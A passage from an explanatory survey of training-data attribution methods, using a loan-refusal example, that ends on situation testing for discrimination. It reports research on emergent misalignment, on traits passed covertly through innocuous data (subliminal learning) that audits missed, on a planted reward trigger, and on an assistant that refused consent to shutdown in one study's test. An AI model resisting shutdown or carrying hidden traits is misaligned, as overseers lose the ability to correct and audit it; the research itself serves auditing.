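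| Borrower removed | Verdict on Q by the three-case vote | Penalty, estimated | Penalty, refitted | Q's score after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | refuse | 2.145 | 2.153 | −1.31 |
| B | refuse | 2.135 | 2.142 | −1.28 |
| C | approve | 1.850 | 1.813 | −0.63 |
| D | approve | 1.860 | 1.825 | −0.65 |
| E | refuse | 1.995 | 1.995 | −0.99 |
| F | refuse | 2.015 | 2.027 | −1.05 |

A now matters almost as much as C, but in the opposite direction, because removing A raises the penalty and lowers Q's score. F, who defaulted after missing three payments, hardly matters because the formula already gives F a score of −4, very close to the target. No single removal gets Q the loan. The same six records can therefore influence the same applicant's score quite differently, depending on how the model learns from them.

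### The influence function

Refitting the model is quick with six borrowers, but retraining a large network once for every training example would take too much computation. The column of estimated penalties comes from a shortcut called the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to modern machine learning. The method has three steps.

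The first step changes the weight of one training example z by a small amount ε, instead of removing it. The parameters that minimise the average loss now depend on ε:

θ(ε) = arg min_θ [ (1/n) · Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ) + ε · ℓ(z, θ) ]

Setting ε to −1/n cancels z's share of the average, which is the same as deleting z.

The second step works out how far the parameters move. At the original minimum the average loss is flat. The extra weight on z tilts it slightly, and the parameters slide until the curve of the average loss balances the tilt. The sharper the curve, the less they move. For a small ε,

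change in parameters ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

The gradient ∇ℓ(z, θ*) lists how the loss on z would change if each parameter rose slightly. The Hessian, H, is a square table of how sharply the average loss curves as the parameters move, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

The third step multiplies this movement by the gradient of the loss on the case in question. With ε at −1/n, the result is

change in loss on Q if z is removed ≈ (1/n) · ∇ℓ(Q, θ*)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

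The superscript T transposes the first gradient from a column into a row, so the product is a single number. A positive number means the loss on Q would rise if z were removed from the training data, so z supports the prediction.

The lending formula has only one parameter, so each gradient is one number. C scores −2.4 and misses its target by 1.5, which gives a gradient of −3.0. H is 3.33, the average squared number of missed payments. Removing C should therefore change the penalty by (1/6) × (−3.0) ÷ 3.33, or −0.15, and raise Q's score from −1 to −0.7. Nobody knows yet whether Q would repay, so the calculation uses the refusal as the correct label and −3.9 as Q's target. Q's gradient is then −5.8, and removing C raises the loss on Q by about 0.87, which means that C supports the refusal.

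The true change in the penalty was −0.19. The estimate differed because one borrower in six is a large share to remove. Removing several examples at once widens the gap. Adding the estimates for C and D gives a penalty of 1.71 and a score of −0.42 for Q. Refitting without C and D gives a penalty of 1.52 and a score of −0.03, which leaves Q just short of approval.

Koh and Liang explain how measuring influence differs from looking for neighbours. A training example has more influence if the model fits it badly, because its gradient is then large, or if it moves the parameters in a direction that raises the loss on few other examples. In a model trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, some training images of a 7 made the model less confident that a test image was a 7. They were correctly labelled, but the model treated them as very different from the test image. A simple measure of overlap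 between the images counted every 7 as helpful.

For a model with millions of parameters, H has trillions of entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by approximating the product of H⁻¹ and Q's gradient. They compute this product once and reuse it for every training example. On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, their estimates closely matched the actual effect of removing each of the 500 most influential images.

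### Tracing the training run, or training on subsets

The influence function uses only the finished model. TracIn, introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020), measures influence during training instead. A neural network learns in many small steps, each of which adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on a few examples. When a step uses C, TracIn adds any reduction in Q's loss to C's total and subtracts any increase. When each step uses one example, the totals for all the training examples add up to the overall reduction in Q's loss.

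Real training uses a batch of examples per step, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls the one-at-a-time assumption unrealistic. Replaying every step would also take too long. The practical version uses a few checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters that developers save during training:

TracIn(z, Q) = Σₜ ηₜ · ∇ℓ(z, θₜ) · ∇ℓ(Q, θₜ)

Here θₜ is the parameters at checkpoint t and ηₜ is the training step size. The product of the two gradients is positive when the same small adjustment would reduce both losses. TracIn avoids the Hessian, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints can make the estimates less accurate. Garima and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle of training was a better guide than the last, because gradients are small by the end of training. An auditor who wants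 to use TracIn should therefore ask for saved checkpoints as well as the finished model.

TracIn also handles duplicates better than deletion does. If C's record appears twice, TracIn assigns influence to both copies because both move the parameters, whereas deleting one copy may have no effect.

Datamodels need no gradients. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and record each model's output for one case, such as Q. They then choose a weight for every training example so that the weights of the examples in a subset add up to roughly the output of the model trained on that subset. *Datamodels* (2022) reports that on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, these sums almost perfectly predicted the average output of 100 models trained on each new subset.

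These weights describe what happens across many training sets, which may differ from what happened in one decision. Suppose the lender runs its three-case vote on random halves of its file. Each half contains three borrowers, so all three vote, and A, B and E get equal weights. Yet removing E from the full file does not change Q's refusal. Nematov and colleagues found a similar problem with a photo that showed both a dog and a fish. About 20% of the models used to fit the datamodel disagreed with the model they wanted to explain.

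Training so many models takes a lot of computation. *TRAK* (2023) describes an approximation that takes less, which treats the network as if it were a linear model of its own gradients. The method compresses each example's gradient into a much shorter list of numbers by random projection and averages the results over a few trained models. Its accuracy depends on how well the linear model approximates the network.

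### Checking the estimates by retraining

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the standard test, which compares estimates of influence with what happens after retraining. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and record its output for a test case. They also predict each output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in that subset. They then calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and recorded outputs, which is 1 if both put the subsets in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average of this correlation over many test cases is the linear datamodelling score.

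Some studies use a simpler version of the test, which removes one example at a time and checks whether the estimates rank the removals correctly. The estimates for the lending formula get a perfect score because they rank all six removals in the right order, even though they understate the effects of C and D by a fifth.

Influence is much harder to estimate in deep networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence-function estimates with the results of retraining on networks of different sizes. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a deep image network. Removing weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small during training, lowered the correlation from 0.97 to 0.51 in one small network. The correlation also varied across test images, from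 0.38 to 0.92 for a single network.

Basu and colleagues give several reasons why influence estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks. The loss of a deep network has many low points, and retraining can end at a different one. The loss also tends to curve more sharply in deeper networks, so an estimate based on a tiny change in an example's weight poorly predicts the effect of removing the example entirely. The Hessian is too large to invert exactly, and approximating the inverse adds more error.

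Retraining is also an unreliable standard for comparison. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. But when Basu and colleagues trained the original model for longer on all the images, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.68. A change that size can easily hide the effect of removing a single image. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues later repeated some of the earlier experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023). According to Nematov and colleagues, the 2023 study concluded that influence functions were less fragile than they had seemed, partly because retraining is too random to be a good standard.

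### A different question from retraining

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) argues that most of the mismatch comes from calculating something other than the effect of retraining, rather than from approximation error. The paper divides the mismatch into five parts, three of which come from this difference. The calculation starts from the finished parameters instead of random ones. It includes a damping term, which makes H invertible but also holds the parameters near their present values. It also treats training as complete, when developers usually stop early. The other two parts are approximation errors, from treating the change as linear and from solving the equations approximately, and both were small.

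Bae and colleagues then define what influence functions do estimate, which is how the model would change if it were made to fit this example less well while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to their current values. They call this the proximal Bregman response function. They computed it directly for five networks trained on handwritten digits and compared it with the influence estimates.

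| Network | Rank correlation with retraining from scratch | With retraining from the finished model | With Bae and colleagues' alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each comparison rests on only 20 removed images, but the pattern is clear. The alternative question may be better for someone looking for bad records, since retraining mixes the effect of removing an example with the effect of training for longer. The alternative question is less useful to Q. If the lender wrongly recorded C's default, Q wants to know whether the lender would have approved the loan with correct records. Answering that requires correcting the record and retraining the model, and judging by the figures in the table, an influence score predicts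 the result poorly.

### Newer methods and remaining disagreements

Recent methods predict the results of retraining much better. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, fix every random choice in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so any difference after retraining must come from the data. They save the model's states during training and work backwards through them to calculate exactly how a small change in each example's weight would have affected the final output.

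Methods that trace the training run usually assume plain gradient descent, but developers train most modern models with AdamW, which rescales each step and carries over momentum from earlier ones. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this mismatch as a fault, rewrites the calculation for AdamW, and tests it by leaving an example out of a single training step.

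| Model | What the researchers removed | Newer method | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, photographs | a random 1% of the data | 0.96 (MAGIC) | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuning | a random 1% of the data | 0.97 (MAGIC) | about chance |
| GPT-2, further training | one example from one step | 0.84 (AdamW version) | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | one example from one step | 0.67 (AdamW version) | 0.33 |

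The figures are rank correlations, and the two pairs of rows come from different tests. MAGIC's predictions get worse as researchers remove more data, up to 20% in the tests. Explaining each output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so MAGIC suits one disputed decision better than a review of thousands. It also works only if the training procedure responds smoothly to small changes in the data. The AdamW figures are for the smallest training steps that Deng and colleagues tried, and with the largest steps the correlation for Llama fell to 0.28.

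Methods for measuring influence can rank training examples differently even when influence is computed exactly. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simple image classifier. Removing an example produced a different ranking from giving it more weight, and the results of taking one training step were almost uncorrelated with those of fully refitting the model. So an auditor who receives a list of influential examples has to ask what change to the training it describes and which model output the influence was measured on.

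The choice of output can greatly affect how well a method works. Li and colleagues gave 20% of a set of training photos wrong labels and tested several methods for finding them. They checked the 10% of photos that each method ranked as most harmful to predictions on a trusted set. Of the photos TracIn selected, 54% had wrong labels when the output was the usual loss, and 83% did when it was the network's raw score for the correct class. The same switch lowered the share for influence functions from 65% to 49%. When photos were selected by similarity alone, 22% had wrong labels, barely more than the 20% expected from picking at random.

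*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tests influence functions in language models. It adds that removing one example at a time tends to miss the effects of groups, such as the double entry of C.

### Why mislabelled examples crowd the lists

Suppose a clerk wrongly records a default for G, who earns 80,000 and missed one payment. Refitting on all seven records raises the penalty from 2 to 2.47. G now scores 5.5 against a target of −3.9, the worst fit in the file. G's gradient is more than eight times as large as C's, so G tops the list of borrowers who support Q's refusal, although the two have little in common. Because the model has only one parameter, G would also top the list for every other refused applicant with a missed payment. Larger models produce more varied lists, but an example with a very large gradient can still appear on many of them. *Unlearning Traces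 the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that TracIn overestimates the influence of such outliers.

Measuring each training example's influence on its own loss is useful for checking data. Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and ranked the photos by this measure, which should be high for a mislabelled photo because the model can learn the wrong label only from that photo. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions. An auditor reviewing the lender's records would want to see G first. Q, who has asked about one decision, would learn more from C and D, unless G's record caused the refusal.

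The RelatIF method gives less weight to examples that affect the model as a whole. Nematov and colleagues object that this also hides unusual examples that are relevant to an unusual case.

### Choosing examples for a purpose

Their own method, AIDE, starts from influence functions but sorts the examples by two facts: whether they support or oppose the prediction, and whether their label matches it. The refitted lending formula puts at least one borrower in each group for Q's refusal:

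| | Defaulted, as the refusal predicts for Q | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the refusal | C, D ("support") | E ("support by contrast") |
| Opposes the refusal | F ("oppose by contrast") | A, B ("oppose") |

E repaid but scores slightly above the target, so including E nudges the penalty up, which counts against Q. The effect is tiny, and AIDE would discard an example like E in a large file, because it keeps only those with exceptionally strong influence. From what remains in each group it picks a few examples with the highest total for

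Σ (0.2 × strength of influence + 0.8 × similarity to the case) + 0.5 × diversity

Similarity comes from the model's embeddings, and diversity is higher when the chosen examples differ from one another. Because similarity has a large weight, G is not on Q's list, but it could appear on the list for another high earner with one missed payment.

AIDE chooses which groups to show based on the user's purpose. For a prediction the user believes is correct, it shows both kinds of support. For one that is hard to judge, it shows "support" and "oppose". For a wrong prediction, it shows all four groups, so that the user can look for bad labels or a misleading pattern. One test used a hard-to-judge case, a joke about tattooed old ladies that the model had classified as spam. The supporting examples included other witty observations that people had labelled as spam, which suggested that the model had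 learned this habit from the labellers.

Nobody knows whether refusing Q was correct. If the lender says it was, AIDE will show Q only C, D and perhaps E, and leave out A and B, so an auditor should ask for all four groups.

To test AIDE, Nematov and colleagues planted rules in a collection of text messages. For example, they added 110 French messages and labelled 88 as spam and 22 as legitimate. When a method explained the classification of a new French message, its supporting examples should have been French spam and its opposing examples French messages labelled legitimate. Across three such rules, 80% to 99% of the examples AIDE listed fitted the rule, compared with 52% to 93% for ordinary influence functions, 48% to 90% for datamodels, 22% to 38% for TracIn and 10% to 59% for RelatIF. The test suits AIDE because AIDE favours similar examples, and messages under the same planted rule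 resemble each other.

Nematov and colleagues also asked 33 volunteers, from master's students to professors, to rate AIDE's explanations. Among those who knew more about machine learning, 88% rated AIDE as effective overall, compared with 80% of the rest. When the model's prediction was wrong, 88% of the more knowledgeable volunteers agreed that the explanation helped them understand the prediction, but only 67% of the others did. The volunteers saw no other method, so the ratings do not show whether AIDE's four groups of examples work better than a plain list of influential ones.

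## Tracing a language model's output to its training data

The lender's file has six rows, each with an outcome, and all bear on the same question. The text used to train a large language model isn't organized into comparable cases with outcomes. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers run trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model and adjust it to predict each token from those before it. To discuss a training example, researchers have to divide the text themselves, usually into documents or passages of a few hundred tokens.

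The output is different too. Suppose the lender gives Q's details to a language model, which replies, "I would decline this loan because two missed payments suggest a high risk of default." The model produces the reply one token at a time, and the probability of the whole reply combines the probabilities of its tokens:

log p(reply | prompt) = Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | prompt, earlier tokens)

An auditor can ask what influenced the whole reply or only the word "decline", and the answers may differ. In either case, a single passage probably had little influence, because many web pages connect missed payments with default and deleting one would hardly change the reply.

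### Finding matching text

The simplest way to trace a reply is to search the training data for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. For one of these models, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the system searches the data from all stages of training, which comprises 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

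The search is fast because it uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text in dictionary order of the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other, and a search that halves the list at each step finds them in about 40 steps. If the phrase isn't there, the search ends where it would have been, and one of the two neighbouring entries shares the longest possible beginning with it. So for each token in the reply, the system looks up all the text from that token to the end, and a single search finds the longest beginning of that text that occurs word for word in the training text.

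OLMoTrace then works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest matching span from each starting point. It drops spans that lie inside longer ones, run past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half.
2. It multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each span and keeps the spans with the lowest results, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply. This favours long spans with unusual words.
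3. It retrieves up to ten passages for each span, chosen at random if more exist.
4. It merges overlapping spans, and passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by BM25, a standard search score that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight.

Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps, which take the most computation, on 98 conversations. These steps took an average of 4.46 seconds per reply, and the replies averaged 458 tokens. GPT-4o rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant to the conversation. In one example, OLMo solved a competition mathematics problem, and the system found one line of its calculation, the number of ways to choose four things from ten, word for word in the training data.

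Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the output or as evidence that the output is true. OLMoTrace doesn't use the model in its search, so it would return the same documents if a different model, or a loan officer, had written the sentence about Q. If "a high risk of default" occurs in thousands of documents, the ten it shows are a random sample. The model may also have learned the connection from documents that word it differently, which an exact search misses.

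Small changes are enough to hide a source. Renaming the variables in computer code, for example, breaks up the matching spans without changing what the code does. In tests for *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace did better than another method on snippets of 7 tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than the other method on a 100-point measure of how near the top the true source ranked.

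A developer can also train a model to name its own sources. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) continues the pretraining of Qwen 2.5 models on documents with identifiers attached. One version adds 1.47 billion tokens of text linking facts to their source documents. The tests score the correctness of the answers and the quality of the citations. A good citation helps a reader check the answer, but the model generates it like any other text, and removing the cited document from training might not have changed the answer.

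### Which models have open training data

Anyone who wants to search a model's training data needs a copy of it. The Allen Institute publishes the full training data for its OLMo models, and *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that several other non-profit projects do the same. Most developers do not publish theirs. Anyone can download the parameters of the open-weight models Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Ministral, but their developers have not released the full training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish neither the parameters nor the training data of their main commercial models. An outside auditor can therefore trace OLMo's replies to its training data, but only the developer could do this for most models that a lender might buy.

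### Influence in models with billions of parameters

Influence functions can connect a reply to passages that share none of its words, but for a large language model both the Hessian and the training gradients take too much computation to calculate directly. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, reduced the computation enough to study models with up to 52 billion parameters.

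Grosse and colleagues replaced the Hessian with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers of the network as independent, so each layer has its own smaller table. EK-FAC builds that table from two still smaller ones, one for the values entering the layer and one for the gradients at its output, and then corrects the scale using gradients of the whole layer. The small tables are easy to invert. Grosse and colleagues also left out the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested EK-FAC on a tiny language model and found that leaving out attention lowered the method's accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523.

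The remaining problem was calculating the training gradients. Doing so for every passage takes about as much computation as pretraining, and a simple search would repeat the work for every reply. One solution was to examine only the 10,000 passages with the most distinctive words in common with the reply, but this excludes relevant passages that don't share its words, which influence functions are supposed to find. The other was to compress the gradients of many replies, keep them all in memory, and compute each training gradient once for the whole batch. Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million passages this way, still only a fraction of the training data.

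They found that influence was spread over many passages. An influence score of 1 means that adding another copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the reply by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no passage scored above 1 for the eight replies they plotted. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the reply. A list of the ten most influential passages could therefore be accurate but omit most of what shaped a reply.

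Larger models were also influenced by passages with a less obvious connection to the reply. In one test, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down, saying it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages contained words such as "continue" and "existing" but were about unrelated subjects, including American bishops after the Revolution. For the 52-billion-parameter model, one of the most influential passages was a science fiction scene about a lonely ship's computer whose crew is about to leave. But the reply came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, and Grosse and colleagues calculated influence on smaller models that had only been pretrained. The results therefore suggest how a model could learn to give such a reply, but they don't explain why this assistant gave it.

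A passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. A passage with the same information in the opposite order could have almost no influence, even if it looked like an obvious source.

### Stating a fact and influencing the answer

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched the entire pretraining data of a model with 8 billion parameters. The data came from C4, a public collection of web text, and contained 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, converts the gradient of each passage z into a shorter list of numbers:

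G(z) = R^(−1/2) · P · [ ∇ℓ(z, θ) / √V ]

Dividing by √V stops parameters with consistently large gradients from dominating. The random projection P compresses billions of numbers to 65,536. R reduces the weight of patterns that many examples share, such as the wording of the question template. TrackStar then scales each list to length one. The influence score is the dot product of the list for a passage and the list for the question and answer. The passage lists need to be computed only once, but they take up 87 terabytes.

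Chang and colleagues tested the method on 5,415 facts, such as the country in which Carleton College is located, and compared it with BM25 and with Gecko, a text-embedding model. For each fact, they checked whether any of the ten top-ranked passages stated it. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each of those passages and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

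| Method | Facts stated in at least one of the top ten passages | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

The text searches were much better at finding passages that stated the fact, while TrackStar found passages that did more to make the model give the answer. In a separate test on sentences from Wikipedia, even the sentences known to state the fact raised the probability of the answer by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's choices. The measure favours TrackStar somewhat, because a single step from the finished model is close to what a product of gradients estimates. It also can't show which passages first taught the model the fact.

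Some influential passages didn't state the fact but could have helped the model guess it. The model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the most influential passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have associated the name with Ethiopia without any information about the man. Other results looked like noise, such as an advertisement for a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia, which was the top passage for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit. Influential passages were more likely to state the fact as models grew and trained on more text, so the gap between the passages that influence an answer and those that state it may be narrower in newer models.

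For an auditor, a text search is the better way to check whether a model's statement has any support. TrackStar is more useful for finding out why the model made the statement, though the passage it returns may give no good reason to believe the statement.

*dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for tracing a model's output to its training data, is on average 3.2 times faster than the fastest earlier libraries. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual calculation by adjusting the model towards and away from a reply and measuring which training samples it then predicts better or worse. They report better results than earlier methods but describe finding the most influential data as a fundamental open problem.

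### Facts and reasoning

Answers that a model has to work out depend on the training data in a different way. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, and used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer.

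They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents. For factual questions, they found the answer for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematical questions, they found it only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, documents elsewhere in the sample contained the results of individual steps but were not among the most influential, so the absence of answers from the sample doesn't fully explain this result.

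The influential documents more often showed how to do the calculation. For each of twenty questions asking for the slope of a line between two points, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included a formula or computer code for finding a slope. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, whereas answers to different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. If a language model worked out Q's score as 3 − 4 = −1, an auditor should expect to find pages that demonstrate subtraction, and the absence of that exact calculation would not be suspicious.

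The sample held 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining data, so Ruis and colleagues can't rule out that the models relied on rare documents outside the sample. They think this is unlikely for such easy sums. They also left out the fine-tuning data, although fine-tuning can greatly change how a model answers.

### Finding the source of unwanted behaviour

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, often a few thousand, so researchers can check influence estimates by retraining the model. Much of the recent work concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on other subjects.

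Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. An AI judge rated about 45% of the model's answers to 44 questions as misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Each figure averages 12 training runs. They also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a program that rates how harmful a text is, but removing the ones it rated most harmful had no significant effect.

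So the influence scores contained information that a reader looking for the worst advice might miss, although removing the top-scoring fifth of the examples still left a badly misaligned model. The scores also worked best on the model that produced them. Scores from different models were broadly similar on which examples were harmful but differed on which mattered most, so an auditor can't assume that a list made with one model applies to another.

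Measuring influence on a single reply tends to favour training examples with similar wording. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) instead measure influence on a trait. They find a direction in the model's internal numerical values that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", then calculate which training examples push the model in that direction. On four data sets that mixed good and bad examples, this method was the best of the four they tried for choosing which examples to remove. A rough version that only checks how strongly each example activates the direction took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions.

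Training data that looks like a plausible source of a behaviour may not cause it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced internal features linked to misalignment back to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on those documents did not make them misaligned, but fine-tuning on AI-written questions and answers with the same content did, so the format or phrasing seems to matter as well as the subject.

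In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples, and rewards determine which of them it learns from. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, used rewards to teach a small model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", then tested whether influence methods could find the responses that had earned the extra reward. The methods succeeded at more than four times the rate expected by chance, but ranking training steps by gradient size, without any reference to "QZXBT", did as well or better in two of three runs. The methods had mostly found the steps in which the model learned anything at all. Attempts to identify individual responses gave different results from run to run. The study used one small model and one artificial behavior, but an auditor can ask for the same comparison with gradient size before accepting a list of influential examples.

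### When the examples look unrelated

A person reading a list of influential training examples may not be able to see what the examples have to do with the output. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported such a case, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They gave one language model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls and had it generate unrelated material such as lists of numbers. When they filtered out any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a student model on the rest, the student often acquired the trait.

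*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports the same result using 10,000 number lists for each trait. When the test was extended to politicians, a Qwen student mentioned Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on lists from an ordinary teacher. But Ministral hardly changed, and Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on lists from teachers that favored them.

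The effect may also depend on how the student learns. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the prompt matched the one used in training and in 13% when there was no system prompt, compared with 9% before training.

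*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) shows that traits can also pass in other ways when student models learn to match a teacher model's outputs. Madl removed the name of a favoured company or product from the training targets, but the student's probability of producing it still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its earlier level, because related words carried the preference. A tendency to agree with users also passed to students, at about 63% of its strength in the teacher, and none of the four audits Madl tried detected it.

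These results limit every method that explains an output by showing similar-looking examples. Searching the number lists for "owl" would find nothing, and comparing the meaning of texts would not help. An influence method could in principle rank the right lists highly, because it uses gradients, but the reader would still see only numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish lists by a teacher with a trait from ordinary lists, and it scored 0.53, compared with 0.50 for guessing. If a lender fine-tuned a model on a supplier's AI-generated data, a prejudice in the supplier's model might reach the lender's even if no example would look suspicious to an auditor. Knowing which model generated the data would help the auditor.

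The auditor can also examine the student directly. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compares the changes that LoRA made to a student's parameters with the directions in the original model that represent particular words. Without using the training data, this method ranked the true trait in the top three of 30 possible answers for all 30 students tested. Preventing the transfer is harder, because the methods that *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reviews require the developer to know in advance which trait to look for.

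## Using matched cases to test for unequal treatment

An auditor who can't find a prejudice in a model's training data can look for it in the model's decisions. The auditor then uses comparison cases to check whether people who resembled Q but belonged to another group got better results, rather than to explain why the lender refused Q.

### Situation testing

Situation testing began as a field experiment. Investigators send out pairs of actors, or pairs of applications, that match in everything except race or sex, and compare the responses. Guidance for US bank examiners describes a version that uses real files. If a bank refused a minority applicant because of high debts, the examiner looks for other applicants with similar debts whom the bank approved. In 2011 Luong, Ruggieri and Turini turned situation testing into a program that searches a whole file of decisions. *Counterfactual Situation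 Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) describes how the program works.

Suppose Q is a woman who suspects that the lender refused her because of her sex. The six past borrowers are no use here, since all of them got loans. The auditor needs the lender's file of decisions, including refusals. Using a distance that ignores sex, the program finds the k women and the k men most similar to Q, and calculates

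difference = share of similar women refused − share of similar men refused

With k = 4, if the lender refused three of the four women and one of the four men, the difference in refusal rates is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The comparison includes the other women because Q's refusal might be an exception. If the lender approved most women like her, her refusal is weak evidence of how it treats women.

To answer the question about the group, the auditor can repeat the test for every woman in the file. This shows how many women were in Q's position and, unlike an overall gap in approval rates, which ones.

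### Sample size and threshold

Four people on each side are too few to rule out chance. In the table, the difference stays at 0.50 and only the number of people changes. The third column gives the probability of a split at least this unfavourable to women if the lender had refused the same number of people at random.

| Similar women refused | Similar men refused | Probability by chance | Lower limit of the difference |
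|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 24% | −0.004 |
| 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7% | 0.14 |
| 9 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 2% | 0.21 |

The last column uses Alvarez and Ruggieri's formula for a one-sided 95% confidence limit, where p is the refusal rate in each group:

lower limit = difference − 1.645 × √{ [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / k }

A limit above zero counts as statistically significant. The formula is an approximation and is inaccurate for small groups. It puts the first row very close to significance, although chance would produce such a split about one time in four. If the lender refused all the women and none of the men, the formula would give zero uncertainty, however few people there were. Alvarez and Ruggieri point to exact methods for small samples.

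The auditor also has to decide how large a difference matters. Alvarez and Ruggieri set the threshold at zero. If a court tolerated differences of up to 0.20, only the difference in the last row would be significantly above the threshold. Testing many people can also produce false positives. An auditor who tests 1,000 women at the 5% level could get up to about 50 significant results by chance.

Larger groups reduce the role of chance, but each person added is less like Q than the people already included. Field tests often use groups of 30. If k is large enough to include everyone in the file, the result is the overall gap in refusal rates between women and men.

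### When the matches are only close

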